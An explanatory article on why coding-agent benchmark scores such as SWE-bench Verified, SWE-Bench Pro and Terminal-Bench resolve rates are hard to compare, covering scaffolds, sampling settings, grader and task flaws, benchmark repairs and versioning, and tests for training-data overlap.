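# Comparing coding-agent benchmark scores across open and proprietary systems: scaffolds, sampling settings and training-data overlap

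## What a resolve rate measures and what can differ behind it

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it open and edit files, run commands and read the output. Researchers and companies rank coding agents by resolve rate, the percentage of a benchmark's tasks for which the agent's solution passes the benchmark's tests. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in public software projects. Developers often quote a score on SWE-bench or one of its successors when they release a new model.

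Some of these models are proprietary, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's products or interface. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model. If a proprietary model scores 80% and an open-weight one 76%, the proprietary model may be a little better, but the scores can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the models. Following one task from start to finish helps show where those reasons come in.

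### One task, from bug report to verdict

Django is a popular Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported to Django's maintainers that it would accept a username ending in a line break. Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted text. This pattern ended with `$`, which in Python allows a line break at the end. Grosse suggested replacing the markers at both ends of the pattern with `\A` and `\Z`. The contributor who wrote the fix found that changing the opening marker made no difference and replaced only the closing one, in two places.

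The SWE-bench task `django__django-11099` came from this. An agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). It is not given the human-written fix, known as the reference patch or gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

The agent then works in a loop. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. In a typical case that Anthropic published from its own runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, ran it, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted after 12 steps. Some other tasks took more than 100 steps. Following the same routine on the username bug, the agent would give the validator a name ending in a line break, see that it was accepted, change the pattern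 and try again. The agent submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

Next comes the grader, the software that runs the hidden tests on the agent's patch and records pass or fail. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, describe its steps. It restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs the software, adds the tests from the original fix, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Two lists of tests decide the result:

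- FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. For the username task, the validators must now refuse a name with a line break at the end.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human fix. They catch damage to the rest of the code.

The median SWE-bench task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, and all of them must pass for the task to count as resolved. A missing test result counts as a failure, as does a patch that the grader cannot apply. There is no partial credit, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one previously passing test gets the same zero as an agent that changes nothing.

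The tests check behaviour, so a patch need not resemble the reference patch to pass. An agent that copied Grosse's suggestion, with both markers changed, should have passed too. However, a pass is limited evidence that a fix is correct, because the grader runs only the test files that the original fix changed, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out. Some tests also reject correct fixes.

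### Where the benchmarks came from

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, then ran those tests to confirm that at least one went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. For the first scores, a search tool picked files that seemed relevant and the model wrote a patch from them, without an agent. Claude 2, the best model in the main comparison, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the reference patch edits.

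SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible because their tests checked for details missing from the issue. To fix this, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in Verified come from the rest. Brand and Denain report that the annotators thought an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the 500 within an hour, and that nearly half come from Django. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

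Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have harder tasks that are less likely to appear in training data. Its reference patches average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Each task lists its requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, the functions and classes that the agent must provide. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 remain unpublished for a later check on overfitting.

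Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a container (an isolated, ready-made computing environment), and tests then check what the agent produced there. Early tasks included building a Linux kernel from source and fitting a curve to laboratory measurements. Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and its makers have revised it often. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that one reason was a task that involved downloading from YouTube, which could work one day and fail the next as the site changed its bot protections. Version 4.1 has 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

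### A better system or a better model

In its account of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, Anthropic stressed that SWE-bench evaluates a whole agent, not just a model. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. (Many sources call the scaffold a harness or an agent framework.) Scaffolds vary widely. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early one, supplies a file viewer, an editor and search commands, while Terminus, which the Terminal-Bench team wrote as a neutral test bed, supplies only a terminal. A benchmark score therefore measures a system, meaning a model together with its scaffold and settings.

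Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, put this formally. For a system f and a benchmark of M tasks, the score is

y(f) = (1/M) × Σ E[s(f(t))], summed over every task t.

Here f(t) is the record of one attempt at task t, and s is the grader's verdict on that record, 1 or 0. E averages over the randomness in f, since the same system may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The model is part of f, along with everything else in the system, so the formula has no separate term for it.

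People want a resolve rate to support two different claims. The first is that one system, as shipped, is better than another. This matters to a company choosing a coding tool for its engineers, which has little reason to care whether the model or the scaffold makes the difference. The second is that one model would still do better than another with everything else equal. This matters to someone who plans to put the model into their own scaffold, or who wants to know how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones.

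The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with an early retrieval-based scaffold and 28.3% with one named CodeR. The early scaffold was very crude, and more recent differences can be much smaller. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% with Terminus 2, though a gap of five points is still enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

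In an invented example, system A solves 400 of the 500 Verified tasks (80%) and system B solves 380 (76%). Suppose the two models are equally able, so both would solve 380 under B's conditions if A's model had not seen some of the fixes in training. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each difference adds to or subtracts from A's count. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

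| What differs | System A | System B | Effect on A's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | The developer's own, with faulty test environments repaired | The official release | +3 |
| Training data | Included the fixes for some tasks | Excluded them | +3 |
| Network access | Blocked | Open, with some fixes within reach | −6 |
| Scaffold | Built for this model | A simple one shared by many models | +6 |
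| Reasoning effort | Highest | Medium | +5 |
| Attempts per task | Four, with a selector choosing one patch | One | +7 |
| Time limit | Eight hours | One hour | +2 |
| Total | | | +20 |

Real effects would not add up this neatly, since a longer time limit and an extra attempt may each lead to a solution for the same task. If A's advantages had been worth 40 tasks, B's model would have been better by 20 tasks, even with the same scores of 80% and 76%. The gap is slightly more reliable as a comparison of products, because the scaffold and the effort setting are part of what a customer gets. The different graders and B's access to published fixes would still distort it.

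An evaluator may publish about as many settings as the table contains. The research group Epoch AI has a page on its own runs, *SWE-bench Verified*, that specifies the prompt, the tools, token caps, a block on network access, the removal of later repository history, and a set of 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and re-evaluated key models, and their scores improved significantly.

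### What an outsider can see and control

An outside evaluator can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, so a test next year can run on the same model. They can also choose the temperature (how random the output is) and every other sampling setting. But they have to make choices that a proprietary developer would have made for them. Deng and colleagues, for example, hosted their open-weight models on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and used a parser to turn the models' text into tool calls. Another evaluator could set up the same weights differently and get a different score.

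A developer can release a model's weights while keeping its training data secret, and the weights do not reveal that data. Jimenez and colleagues disclosed more about SWE-Llama, an open model from the original SWE-bench project. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 repositories, none among the 12 in the benchmark, and trained the model on the roughly 10,000 pairs that were short enough. This disclosure covers only the last stage of training, because they started from CodeLlama, which had already been trained on other data.

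Outside evaluators of a proprietary model can see its version name and the settings the interface exposes, but not its weights or, usually, its training data. The developer controls which model the name refers to and how long it stays available. Deng and colleagues reported using the latest versions as of 18 September 2025, and whether anyone can repeat that test depends on the developers. Evaluators may know even less about finished products. Epoch AI warns in its notes on Terminal-Bench that some agent tools fix or vary the reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can neither discover nor correct.

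An open-weight model can run in a closed scaffold. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 scaffolds but excluded Claude Code, Cursor's agent and several others because their code was not available to inspect. In the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, the open-weight GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each ran in their own developer's scaffold. GLM 5.2 scored 5.1% and the leader scored 34.4%. A gap that large is probably due largely to the models, but the results do not show how much of it is.

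On a leaderboard that mixes all of these, readers know much more about some entries than others. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) looked at the top of the Verified leaderboard in December 2024. Amazon, in first place, promised details of its method later, and the second-place entry came with none. OpenHands, whose code is public, was third using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's entry with the same version of the model was ninth. Outsiders could investigate why OpenHands did better than Anthropic with the same model, but not why the top two entries did better than the rest.

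This also skews criticism. Researchers can inspect an open scaffold and test an open-weight model in ways that no interface allows, and they sometimes find problems. An undocumented entry in the same table may have the same problems and look better only because nobody could check it.

### The order of checks

Some differences invalidate a comparison and others only shift its result, so checking for the invalidating ones first saves work. When the details published with a score don't show whether two systems differed in one of these ways, it is safest to assume they did.

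1. Did both systems face the same tasks, in the same version, with the same grader? If not, the two percentages measure different things.
2. Did either model's training data contain the tasks or their fixes?
3. Could either agent reach the published answers during the test?
4. Did both models run in the same scaffold? A claim about systems does not require this, but a claim about models does.
5. Did the temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts match?
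6. Did the hardware, time limits and model hosting match?
7. Is the remaining gap larger than chance would produce? This comes last because a gap can be far too large for chance and still come entirely from, say, the number of attempts.

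## Check that both scores come from the same tasks and the same grader

The same system's score can change by ten points or more if somebody drops the tasks that won't run, corrects an instruction, tightens a test, or decides to count timeouts as failures.

You can't reliably tell from a benchmark's name which tasks a score covers. "SWE-bench" may mean the original benchmark, Lite or Verified, and Princeton researchers keep a separate leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, an even smaller subset. When OpenAI introduced Verified in 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it with the Agentless scaffold, about double the same model's earlier score on the original benchmark.

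### Tasks left out of the count

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 74.9% on Verified. It left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, according to the notes to *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of 477 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be about 71.4% if the missing 23 counted as failures, and about 76% if it had solved them all.

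The same sum works for any score with tasks missing. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, and the whole benchmark has N, its full score lies somewhere between

p × n / N and (p × n + N − n) / N.

The two differ by (N − n) / N, whatever p is, which comes to 4.6 points for GPT-5. Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its own runs, so its scores have an uncertainty of 3.2 points. It notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives an uncertainty of 2.2 points, and all 500 for later releases. Epoch usually leaves a task out because its tests need network access or its repository clashes with the software versions the task specifies.

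OpenAI later fixed its infrastructure and switched to all 500 tasks, as it confirmed in *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*, published at the time, gives GPT-5's score at high reasoning effort as 72.8%, or 364 tasks, which is inside the range. If OpenAI changed nothing else about the test, which is hard to know, GPT-5 solved about seven of the 23 added tasks.

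You can sometimes tell from the percentage alone that the denominator has changed. One run on 500 tasks can only produce multiples of 0.2%, so it can't produce OpenAI's 74.9%. One run on 477 tasks can't produce it either, since 357 solved tasks make 74.8% and 358 make 75.1%. The figure is probably an average over several runs.

The best remedy is to score both systems on the tasks they share. OpenAI named the 23 tasks it left out, so anyone can remove the same ones from a rival's score, but this takes the rival's task-by-task results and not just its overall percentage. If a rival solved 370 of the 500 tasks (74.0%), including 8 of the 23, then it solved 362 of the other 477 (75.9%), which puts it ahead of GPT-5 instead of behind.

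### Testing the grader with the right answer

An evaluator can find out how often the grader and its environments go wrong by submitting the reference patches, which should all pass, as if an agent had written them. In *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), the Centre for Software Excellence, a software engineering group, reported trying this on Verified. Only 454 of the 500 reference patches passed in its first setup, and 481 passed after it downloaded the official container images again. The group blamed part of the remaining shortfall on its corporate network, which forced every container to use proxy settings that some repositories could not handle. Outside that network, it ran all the reference patches ten times, and an average of 492.8 passed. Seven tasks failed every time and two failed once each.

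A perfect agent would therefore have scored about 91% in the first setup. A developer that has repaired its environments could report up to nine points more than an outsider who tests the same system on unrepaired images. This is especially likely to affect open-weight models, because anyone can test them on any machine.

The effect was larger on FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks that involve adding features to Python projects. The group found that the reference patches passed only 37% of the time on average, and GPT-5 scored 21.8%. After a round of environment fixes, the reference patches passed 83% of the time and GPT-5 scored 41%.

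A scaffold can also cause the tests to run on code the agent didn't change. The version of OpenHands that the group used copied each repository into a new directory, but the tests still ran against the package installed in the old one. The agent's changes therefore had no effect on the result until the group worked around this. The group recommends submitting an empty patch as well, which should score 0%. If evaluators publish both results next to a model's score, readers can see what range of scores was possible.

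### Attempts that end without a clear verdict

Some attempts are cut short because the agent runs out of time, the container crashes or the model provider drops the connection. Evaluators make their own rules for handling these attempts, and those rules can affect scores more than the difference between two models does.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, and 65 of those patches passed. It scored 94.9%, but would have scored 84.7% if timed-out attempts had counted as failures.

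The rule makes less difference where unfinished work is rarely good enough to pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents ran out of time on Terminal-Bench and the work they had left behind was graded, 11.8% of those attempts passed. Roughly 27% of all attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as sandbox crashes and authentication errors, and the paper excluded these from its analysis of why agents fail. A system that passed 60% of the remaining attempts would score about 44% if the excluded ones counted as failures.

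Another option is to repeat the attempt. In a separate comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues reran any attempt that timed out or crashed without passing, and counted the second result. This is sensible for crashes, but for timeouts it gives slow agents a second chance that an agent with a quick wrong answer doesn't get. They applied the rule to every combination of model and scaffold, so their own comparison is fair, but their scores aren't comparable with scores from an evaluation that allowed no repeats.

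### How many tasks are flawed

Even a grader that runs perfectly can reject a correct fix, because the hidden tests may demand something that nobody told the agent about. OpenAI looked for such tasks in the February 2026 audit that led it to give up on Verified. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

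- In 49, the tests insist on particular implementation details and reject other correct fixes.
- In 26, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention.
- The remaining 7 have various other problems.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human author's solution included a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before any test of behaviour runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the agent reads about only one.

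The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, where flaws were more likely to turn up. The 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of all of Verified, and that is a minimum, since OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit.

A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23.4%) for tests that demand too much. It flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators thought would take under 15 minutes, 25% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% of the longer ones. This is a problem because strong systems differ most on the hard tasks. Regrading changed the verdict for 72% of patches on the flagged tasks, but it also changed a third of the verdicts on control tasks, so some of the effect may come from the regrading method.

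Vals AI, a company that runs its own model evaluations, measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, although no system could score above 83.6% if the 82 tasks in OpenAI's audit were impossible. If Vals used all 500 tasks with the original tests, the system failed only 15, so it solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. Agents may guess some of the missing details. OpenAI also found evidence that models which saw a task in training have an advantage, since they may know the name that the tests require. Flawed tasks therefore don't lower every score by the same amount, and they may favour whichever model saw more of the answers.

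SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI had recommended, also turned out to have many broken tasks. By July 2026, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had published a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed as closely.

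Some of these flaws raise scores, such as weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose weak tests more often than any other problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

### How the repair of SWE-Bench Pro worked

Dan and colleagues published their repaired version in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that automated audits had flagged. The table groups the tasks by their main defect.

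| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or container decides the result | Correct fixes fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something missing from the instruction | Correct fixes fail | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction gives away parts of the tests or solution | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct fixes fail | 10 | 5 |
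| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Incomplete fixes pass | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The repaired tasks total 480, or 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken, because a task counts as repaired if any of its own files changed. For 223 of them, only grading files changed, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole repository's. The "other" row also includes 15 instructions that the engineers reworded without fixing any defect.

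The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour the hidden tests check, without revealing how the reference patch achieves it. They did not alter tests to match an instruction. When the tests themselves were at fault, they generally removed the task.

Someone who rewrites an instruction while looking at the tests can easily miss a gap, because they already know what the tests check. So each rewritten instruction went to a second engineer, who wrote a solution from it without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The edit was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instruction contains enough information, but this check can't detect an instruction that contains too much, since an engineer could also pass by copying a reference patch spelled out in the text.

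Two of the repairs affect old results differently. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, a correct patch had to edit a configuration file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The two edits clashed, and grading failed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to clashes like this. The new grader restores the file first, so the same patch now passes. In a task from the vulnerability scanner vuls, the tests expected an application to appear as `Sample`, but agents reasonably read the instruction as asking for `Sample.app`. Once the instruction mentioned removing the extension, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before. The old flipt scores can be corrected by regrading saved patches, but agents have to redo the vuls task because the new instruction would lead them to write different patches.

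When a task's instructions and tests disagree, people repairing the benchmark differ on which to change. Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, changed the instructions in its corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests in their Terminal-Bench 2.1, arguing that an instruction which states what the grader expects gives the agent part of the solution. Dan and colleagues worry that relaxing a test to suit an instruction changes what the test measures. Both concerns seem reasonable, but these different choices mean that two repaired versions of one benchmark can differ in difficulty. Z.ai's version also tells agents on five tasks that they cannot view images, which would put a model that can view them at a disadvantage.

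SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair by another team, refines 102 tasks, so a "SWE-Bench Pro" score from late 2026 could come from the original task set, V2 or Verified. V2 also blocks network access, so the difference between an old score and a V2 score can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

### Whether repairs change the ranking

If a repair lifted every system equally, old rankings would still hold. Buchanan and colleagues tested this by running 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, which differ in 28 of 89 tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Without ties, it is

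ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is how many places each one moved. For 19 systems, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical system moved by one or two places. The largest move was three. A swap between first and second place would lower ρ by less than 0.002, so a high correlation gives almost no information about who is in front.

Five tasks produced about 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. One of them asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, and its test failed any agent that left another file in the directory, such as a compiled program. After the repair, its success rate rose from 5% to 80%. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so strong agents had more to gain. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places in the ranking, while the two weakest agents fell further behind. Some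 repairs made tasks stricter. On a typesetting task where a broken environment had let wrong answers pass, the success rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, found more movement. They had an AI agent check each task and records of past attempts for flaws, then deleted the flagged tasks and recalculated public leaderboards from the existing results. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three entries on Verified kept their places, but lower entries moved by up to eight places. When they deleted only tasks with major flaws, most Verified entries moved by two places or fewer.

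The major-flaw result is more trustworthy than the minor-flaw result. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of the 25 major findings they sampled from Verified, but with 63% of a sample of minor findings from 12 benchmarks. The researchers define a minor flaw as one that a competent developer could overcome with some work. Deleting tasks with minor flaws probably removes some that are hard but fair.

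The eight-place moves also came from small changes in score. The entry that fell eight places started two points ahead of the one that rose eight and finished half a point behind it. After the deletions, fourth and fifteenth place were 0.8 points apart. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports similarly close scores on the original leaderboard, where the top two entries solved 396 tasks each and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The 19 agents on Terminal-Bench were much more spread out, with the weakest below 40%, which helps keep a rank correlation high.

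Repairing a benchmark seems to preserve the order of widely separated systems and change the order of close ones, but even a lead of several points can reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 in the ForgeCode scaffold led Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-KIRA by 7.1 points, 81.8% to 74.7%. After Wang and colleagues removed every flagged task, GPT-5.4 trailed by 0.9 points. A four-point gap between scores from different versions of a benchmark is therefore not enough to tell which system is better.

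Corrections can also lower scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter tests for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks, written to catch wrong patches that the original tests let through. With these tests, the average resolve rate dropped by 14.56 points, and four of the top five agents changed rank. An earlier project, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks and lowered the average by 0.70 points. The stricter tests can be wrong too, and the SWE-ABS researchers had to correct theirs on 53 tasks. One way of cleaning up Verified adds about ten points to the average score and another subtracts nearly fifteen, which is a good reason not to treat any corrected score as the true one.

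### Version numbers that tell evaluators what to redo

With its 4.0 release, Terminal-Bench adopted version numbers that show whether old results still count. A version has the form x.y.z, and the number that changes determines what an evaluator must do:

| Number that changes | What changed in the benchmark | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| x | Tasks, instructions, tools, or the agent's time and computing resources | Run the agents again |
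| y | The grader, for example an overly strict test | Grade the saved attempts again |
| z | Documentation, or repairs that don't affect results | Reuse them |

Under this scheme, the flipt repair would change y and the vuls repair would change x. Version 4.0 changed x because its makers adjusted time and memory limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Two of the removed tasks had public solutions, two triggered refusals from models, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two had become so easy that every current model solved them in all five attempts.

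Removing easy tasks from a benchmark lowers scores. If a system solved 30 of 70 tasks (42.9%) and two of those solved tasks were removed, its score would drop to 28 of 68 (41.2%). Someone comparing the two percentages could easily mistake the drop for a decline in performance.

The versioning scheme doesn't apply to older releases. Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, so it would have been 3.0 under the new rules. The small change in version number therefore doesn't mean that 2.0 and 2.1 scores are comparable.

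Regrading takes few resources, but it is only possible if someone kept the agents' output. Rerunning the tasks requires access to the model, and a developer may have withdrawn a proprietary one. The only fair comparison is then to test the newer model on the old version of the benchmark, using the same tasks and grading rules as for the withdrawn model.

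## Test for training-data overlap

Training-data overlap, also called contamination, occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark tasks, their fixes or closely related material. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the tasks come from popular public repositories and many developers train models on public code.

Training-data overlap distorts a comparison between two systems when it raises one system's score more than the other's. If overlap added five points to each score, both would be too high, but the gap between them would still be accurate. Few developers publish their training data, so evaluators mostly have to infer overlap from how a model behaves.

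### How the answers get in

Overlap is most direct when the training data includes the benchmark task itself. GitHub has the issue, the discussion and the human-written fix for SWE-bench tasks, and SWE-bench republishes them as a dataset.

A model can also learn an answer from a later version of the same library. In the task `django__django-14725`, the hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned the parameter and attributed it to Django 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1 and described the change in the release notes. It's debatable whether this should count against the model, since an experienced Django developer might have known it too, but such knowledge won't help with a company's private code.

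Fine-tuning can also create overlap, because developers often train existing models further on SWE-bench-style tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) released 21,336 such tasks for this purpose in *SWE-rebench*. A training set can leave out every task in Verified and still come from the same repositories. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 Django tasks in the original SWE-bench, about 620 of which are not in Verified.

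Developers can also fit the scaffold to the benchmark without changing the model. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that developers often build and tune scaffolds on subsets of SWE-bench, so the prompts and tools may suit those tasks better than others.

What an outsider can check depends on the route:

| Route | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Task or fix in the training text | Search the training data if the developer published it. Otherwise probe the model, including the probability it gives to the exact fix | Probe the model through its interface |
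| Later versions and release notes | Compare the stated training cutoff with the library's release dates, and ask about later features | The same |
| Fine-tuning on the same repositories | Read the fine-tuning set if it is public, and compare the model with the one it started from | Usually only the developer's word |
| Scaffold tuned on test tasks | Read the scaffold's code and history if they are public, and run it on other tasks | The same, but the native scaffold is often closed |

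Many open-weight models are released without their training data, so for them the first row also depends on probing. Having the weights makes the probing better because an evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to each word of a reference patch, which most proprietary interfaces don't allow.

### Asking a model to recite the fix

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns per task to get the other model to reveal something it hadn't been told. GPT-5 could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the other model had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

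All three models reproduced a reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI didn't publish how many, so the probe can't show which model had the most exposure. OpenAI did publish one example from each model, and some are more convincing than others.

Gemini's example is the username bug, `django__django-11099`. Given only the task ID, it wrote the new pattern for both validators, with the correct line numbers. Like the merged fix, its patch changed only the closing marker, although the issue had suggested changing the opening marker too. Gemini's training data clearly included the fix or the corrected source code. That doesn't prove it included SWE-bench, because the number in the ID is also the pull request's number on GitHub.

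GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and method, and also added a check for a missing password, as the human author had. The hint didn't mention the password, so this is fairly good evidence of training-data overlap.

The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker. Claude quoted a comment and a condition from the Astropy library word for word, but those lines were in the library before the fix, which deletes them. Any agent working on the task could have read them by opening the file. Claude may have memorised the old source code without having the fix in its training data. GPT-5's question had also already mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion.

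*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall. Human experts gave each model a task ID and a few pieces of the issue, revealed more each round, and compared the replies with the hidden fix. For every model, more than 65% of the Verified tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is more useful because the 65% includes weaker recall, such as naming an affected file or function, which someone who knows the library could often work out.

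A failed probe is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a fix in training, since a different question might have worked. The model may also remember the fix too vaguely to quote it but still benefit from that memory during a task.

### From recall to a higher score

A recalled fix raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. Let p be the system's chance of solving task t as it is, and q its chance if the model had never seen the answer. Over M tasks, overlap then adds

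(1/M) × Σ (p − q), summed over every task t.

Having seen the fix in training probably adds close to nothing to a model's score on the username bug, because the issue specifies which characters to change and almost any current model would get it right anyway. Gemini's recitation is very good evidence that it was exposed to the fix, but that exposure is very poor evidence that its score is inflated.

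Suppose a model can recite part of the fix for 18% of tasks and would have solved 80% of those without recall. Recall can then add at most 0.18 × 0.20, or 3.6 percentage points, to its score. If the model would have solved only half of them, the limit is 9 points. The same amount of recall can therefore raise a weaker model's score more, and recalling hard tasks can raise a score more than recalling easy ones. Evaluators who report a recall rate should also report how hard the recalled tasks are.

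### Finding the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the reference patch. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

The comparison with other tasks is what makes this informative. The abstract gives a maximum of 53% for popular repositories outside SWE-bench, though the paper's own chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. Averaging the ten models in that chart gives:

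| Tasks | All tasks | Tasks whose issue names no file or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular repositories | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues think the models have memorised individual tasks and also have a general bias towards the 12 SWE-bench repositories. The averages support the first claim better than the second. If the models knew those repositories unusually well, they should have done better on new issues from them than on issues from NumPy or pandas, but they scored about the same.

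Differences in the tasks could explain only a little of the drop. The developers who screened Verified removed vague issues, which makes the right file easier to guess, but the models did nearly as well on the original SWE-bench tasks that aren't in Verified. Changes to the codebase are a bigger problem. Newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when the model was trained, and a model that had learned Django's older layout without memorising any fixes would also do worse on them.

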